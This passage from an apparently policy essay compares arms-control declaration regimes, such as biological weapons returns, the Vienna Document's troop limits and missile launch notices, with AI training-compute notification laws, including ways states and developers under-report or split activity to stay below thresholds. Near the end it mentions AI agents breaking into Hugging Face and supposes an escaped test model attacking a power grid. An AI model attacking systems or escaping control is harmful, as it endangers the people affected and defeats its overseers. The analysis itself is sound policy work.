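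Other suspected sites did appear in the returns. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed 64 people, according to the Soviet doctors in charge. The United States blamed an accident at a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson noted that the Soviet returns described this laboratory. Listing it did not settle the cause of the outbreak, because the authorities had not let outsiders visit the city to examine the evidence.

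The lack of inspection also made it hard to clear up a false accusation. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, partly because witnesses in Southeast Asia had collected samples of a yellow substance. Meselson reported that every sample properly examined under a microscope contained a high proportion of pollen, and that none had proved to be anything other than bee droppings. The US government still stood by the charge in 1991. Inspection can therefore help an honest state too, since its denials may not persuade anyone.

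President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from scientists and managers who worked in its civilian branch, some of whom defected. Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk after the Soviet collapse and concluded that the anthrax had come from the military site. The United States and Britain were still challenging Russia over a continuing programme in 1993, according to *Nuclear blindness*.

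The US State Department (2025) says that Russia never dismantled the programme and has an offensive one today, which Russia denies. In its returns, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about biological defence research. The State Department adds that Russia has never declared any defence ministry sites in its returns. This is hard to reconcile with Meselson's account of the Sverdlovsk laboratory, unless the department means only the returns since the Soviet collapse.

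The department makes a similar complaint about China, which has sent a return every year since 1989 without mentioning the offensive programme that the United States believes it ran until at least the late 1980s. North Korea sent one return, in 1990, to say that it had nothing relevant to report. The department's complaints are one government's assessments, and no inspectorate can confirm or reject them. But they show why the number of returns is a poor measure of honesty, since two of the most regular participants, if the department is right, have left out the most important facts.

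Meselson still thought regular declarations were useful because they give other governments a baseline, so that a suspicious change leads to a specific question and perhaps a visit. He also thought that foreign scientists working at a biological defence laboratory might provide more assurance than a formal inspection. Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside AI companies is based on much the same reasoning.

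### Zapad 2017 and the 13,000-troop limit

European states have exchanged notices of military exercises since the Cold War. The first rules, from 1975, applied to exercises with at least 25,000 troops, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The current rules, in the Vienna Document of 2011, require 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops. If an exercise has at least 13,000 troops, the state must also invite foreign observers. States can also request a limited number of inspections. Like the biological returns, the Vienna Document is politically but not legally binding.

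In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad. According to Belarus.by (2017), Belarus notified other states on 2 August, 43 days before the exercise began. Russia declined to give notice, according to NATO (2017). The official total was 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required observers. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* (2017) breaks this down into 7,200 Belarusian troops, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia.

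Outside estimates were much higher. Before the exercise, Western reports predicted 75,000 to 100,000 Russian soldiers. Afterwards, The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* used public information to put the total at about 48,000, and Newsweek's *Russia's Zapad 17 War Game* (2017) reported independent estimates of around 70,000. ZOiS's *Postscript to Zapad-2017* questioned the highest predictions but said the real number was almost certainly above 12,700.

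Dmitry Gorenburg, a researcher at the American institute CNA, disagreed. He told Business Insider (*Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO*, 2017) that the official count for Belarus and nearby parts of Russia was "probably fairly accurate". He thought the trick was that Russia was holding many other official exercises nearby. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which troops belonged to Zapad. An observer could have counted every soldier at one training ground correctly without knowing whether another exercise 200 kilometres away was part of the same plan.

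Russia had given low figures before. It announced 12,500 troops for its Kavkaz exercise in 2016. Afterwards, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told journalists that 120,000 had taken part, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic War Game Zapad 2017 Has Begun* (2017). He explained that the lower figure counted only those who had fired live ammunition on designated ranges. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017) puts the later total for the same exercise at 222,000. It also mentions a 2008 exercise that Russia announced at 8,000 troops, below the threshold for giving notice, and later put at 15,000.

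An army can avoid observers by describing an exercise of 48,000 troops as four exercises of 12,000, and an AI developer could similarly describe 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training as four projects of 9 × 10^24, each below the EU threshold. The Commission's counting rules make this harder, although the exception for parent models leaves a gap. The dispute over General Gerasimov's explanation was also about what to count, so moving the threshold would not have resolved it.

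The Vienna Document's two limits had one advantage. Belarus's figure of 12,700 was above the lower limit of 9,000, so Belarus had to report it, and other governments could challenge it in public. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends the European Commission nothing, so the Commission has no figure to challenge. A lower threshold, perhaps 5 × 10^24 FLOP, could require only a one-line notice. The Commission could then see whether an unusual number of estimates fell just below 10^25.

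The Vienna Document also has an exemption for exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops. The state must notify others only when such an exercise begins, and must invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption lets armies test their readiness, but it also lets a government move a large force at short notice and call it a drill. In February 2014 Russia announced a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops as its forces were taking control of Crimea. The EU's AI rule has no equivalent exemption, even for a developer that decides partway through a training run to continue past the threshold.

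In 2012 the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly was already considering a resolution to lower the limits on troop numbers, according to its *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). Lower limits would not have helped in early 2022, when Russian forces gathered in Belarus to attack Ukraine. The US State Department found that Belarus failed to give accurate and timely notice of them or to invite observers. Its Baltic neighbours used a procedure in the Vienna Document to ask how many troops were near the Ukrainian border and when they would leave, and the department found that Belarus did not cooperate in good faith. Russia did not take part when Ukraine used the same procedure that February. The procedure could not force either government to answer, but the other states learned something from their refusal.

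Russia has not supplied its yearly military data since December 2021. In January 2024 it said it was responding to states that had stopped carrying out their commitments to Russia. Some failures have had less to do with the war in Ukraine. Uzbekistan, for example, last supplied its data in 2003.

### Notices of missile launches

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. Russia took over the Soviet side of the agreement.

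Both governments benefit from sending these notices because neither wants a missile test to be mistaken for an attack. Early-warning satellites and radar can detect a launch, so each side would soon notice if the other had failed to announce one. A false notice would also endanger the sender. The notices still have to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack because Norway's advance notice had not reached them.

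New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also required launch notices. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped declaring how many warheads and launchers it had deployed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. In its last declaration, in September 2022, it reported 1,549 deployed warheads. But Russia said it would continue to announce launches under the 1988 agreement. It withheld the figures that helped the United States judge its strength, but promised to continue the notices that protected both countries from a false alarm.

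New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States did not respond to a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The 1988 launch notification agreement is separate and has no expiry date. On the day New START ended, a Russian military analyst told the state news agency TASS that the exchange of notices remained essential (*Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Russian officials have since repeated their commitment to the agreement. The two governments do not normally publish the notices, so outsiders have to rely mainly on such statements.

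China has no comparable agreement with the United States. It reportedly gave the Americans little warning before testing a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026. The United States has proposed launch notices among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they had not agreed by May. India and Pakistan maintain their own agreement on launch notices despite hostile relations. Mutual benefit can therefore sustain such an arrangement between enemies, but it has not been enough to bring China into one.

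### The arms control rules beside the AI laws

The table compares the main duties under the arms control arrangements and the three AI laws.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient | Checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Holding nuclear material, or deciding to build a facility | 30 days after the month the agreement takes effect; new facilities on the decision to build | Amounts of material and design of facilities | IAEA | Inspectors measure and take samples | Referral to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
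| Chemical Weapons Convention | Having chemical weapons, or listed chemicals above set amounts | 30 days after joining, then yearly | Sites, chemicals, amounts and plans for destruction | OPCW | Routine inspections and, in theory, challenge inspections | Loss of voting rights, or referral to the UN |
| Biological returns | Membership of the Convention | 15 April each year | Laboratories, defence research, outbreaks, laws, past programmes and vaccine factories | Other members, through a UN office | None | None |
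| Vienna Document | Exercise with at least 9,000 troops | 42 days before | Size, dates, place and purpose | Other participating states | Observers from 13,000 troops, and a few inspections | None |
| US–Russian launch notices | Planned launch of a long-range missile | 24 hours before | Date, launch area and landing area | The other state | Satellites and radar | None |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks at most after the developer knows | Compute figure and method | European Commission | Requests for information and access to models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
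| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Quarterly under the proposed rule | Training plans, security and test results | US Commerce Department | Follow-up questions | Possible civil and criminal penalties |
| SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model, internal use or an incident | At release, normally every three months, or 15 days after discovery | Transparency report, risk summary or incident report | The public or Cal OES | No routine inspection | Up to $1 million per violation |

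The summaries that developers send to Cal OES resemble the biological returns, because no inspector compares them with what happens inside the company. But California can fine a large developer for a materially false summary, and it gives narrow protection to some of the employees who might report one. Insiders provided most of the evidence in the Soviet case, but according to the US State Department, Russia has since made it a crime to disclose information about the former Soviet programme.

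States also have a different reason to comply, because they expect to receive information in return for what they send. If a state's partners stop, it can stop too, as Russia did with its military data. After New START expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. Such a bargain can work without a court, but one side's refusal can end the whole exchange. A developer cannot lawfully stop notifying the Commission because a competitor has stopped, and it learns nothing from its competitors' notices, which are confidential. Its compliance therefore depends more on the threat of a fine.

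A government has more power over a company than an inspectorate has over a state. The European Commission can fine a developer or order its model off the EU market, but the IAEA cannot fine Iran or force its way into the plant at Isfahan. A large developer has some bargaining power because it can delay a launch in Europe or keep a model out of the market, though it would lose sales by doing so. In principle, a notification rule for companies should be easier to enforce than an arms control declaration, provided the regulator has enough staff and knows where to look.

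The comparison with nuclear and chemical weapons is weakest for a finished model. Inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, and they can watch a state destroy a stock of mustard agent. An inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a developer could delete a banned model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy.

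Biological weapons are a closer parallel, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, and the same equipment can be used for medicine or weapons. That is discouraging, since the biological rules have the weakest record of the arrangements in the table. But training a frontier model is easier to check than making a biological weapon because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes a training run more like an enrichment plant in this respect. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of checking a declaration about training, especially during the run, than a declaration about who holds copies of the model afterwards.

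Each of the three AI laws applies only to companies within reach of its jurisdiction, so a Chinese developer that sold its model only in China would not have to notify Brussels or Sacramento. None of the laws makes a state declare its own programmes to another state, and the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a government laboratory trained a model with 10^27 FLOP for its armed forces, that government's rivals in an arms race would receive no notice, even though they might have the strongest reasons to want one.

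### Could states declare their AI work to one another?

States have made some promises to one another about AI, but no known agreement requires them to declare large training runs. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether either country has taken steps in line with that statement. Neither has to report what it has done, so the statement gives the other nothing to check. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which could cover AI but does not have to.

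The United States also issued a political declaration on the military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024. These states promised to test military AI systems carefully and to release appropriate information about how they carry out the declaration's principles, though each state decides what is appropriate. Russia and China had not endorsed it, so the declaration gave the United States no information from its two main military rivals.

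Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2021 that states agree on how to handle incidents involving autonomous military systems, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Baker and colleagues described compute accounting for agreements between rival states. It would check a state's declared use of its chips against measurements.

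A government could object that such a declaration would reveal too much. The location of a data centre would help anyone planning to bomb it, just as the location of the Isfahan plant would. States could exchange compute totals without addresses, but inspectors would then not know which sites to visit. States could also allow inspection only through meters and sealed devices that reveal little about the work. Baker and colleagues favour methods that protect secrets.

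An imbalance between the parties is another obstacle. China has declined to join nuclear arms talks, arguing that it has fewer weapons than the United States and Russia. A country behind in AI could likewise argue that the leader should disclose first, while the leader might fear that a declaration would show others how to catch up. If only honest governments declared their large training runs accurately, they would give up information and get little in exchange. The biological returns show that a state can take part every year and still leave out what its rivals most want to know.

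Rival states might find it easier to agree to report AI incidents than to report training runs. A state gains little safety by announcing a training run, because an unannounced one does not look like an attack. But a break-in by an AI agent can look like an attack, and the victim may not know who is behind it, as Hugging Face did not at first know whose agents had attacked it. If the victim had been another country's power grid, its government might have suspected a hostile state. The developer's government would then have had good reason to explain quickly that a test had gone wrong, and the other government would have had good reason to listen.

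Such a notice would have to arrive within hours, like a warning of a missile launch, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. It would also be harder to believe than a launch warning, because a government that had carried out a cyberattack on purpose could blame an escaped test model, and satellites could not distinguish the two. The victim would need to see the developer's logs, so the two states would have to agree in advance on who could examine them.
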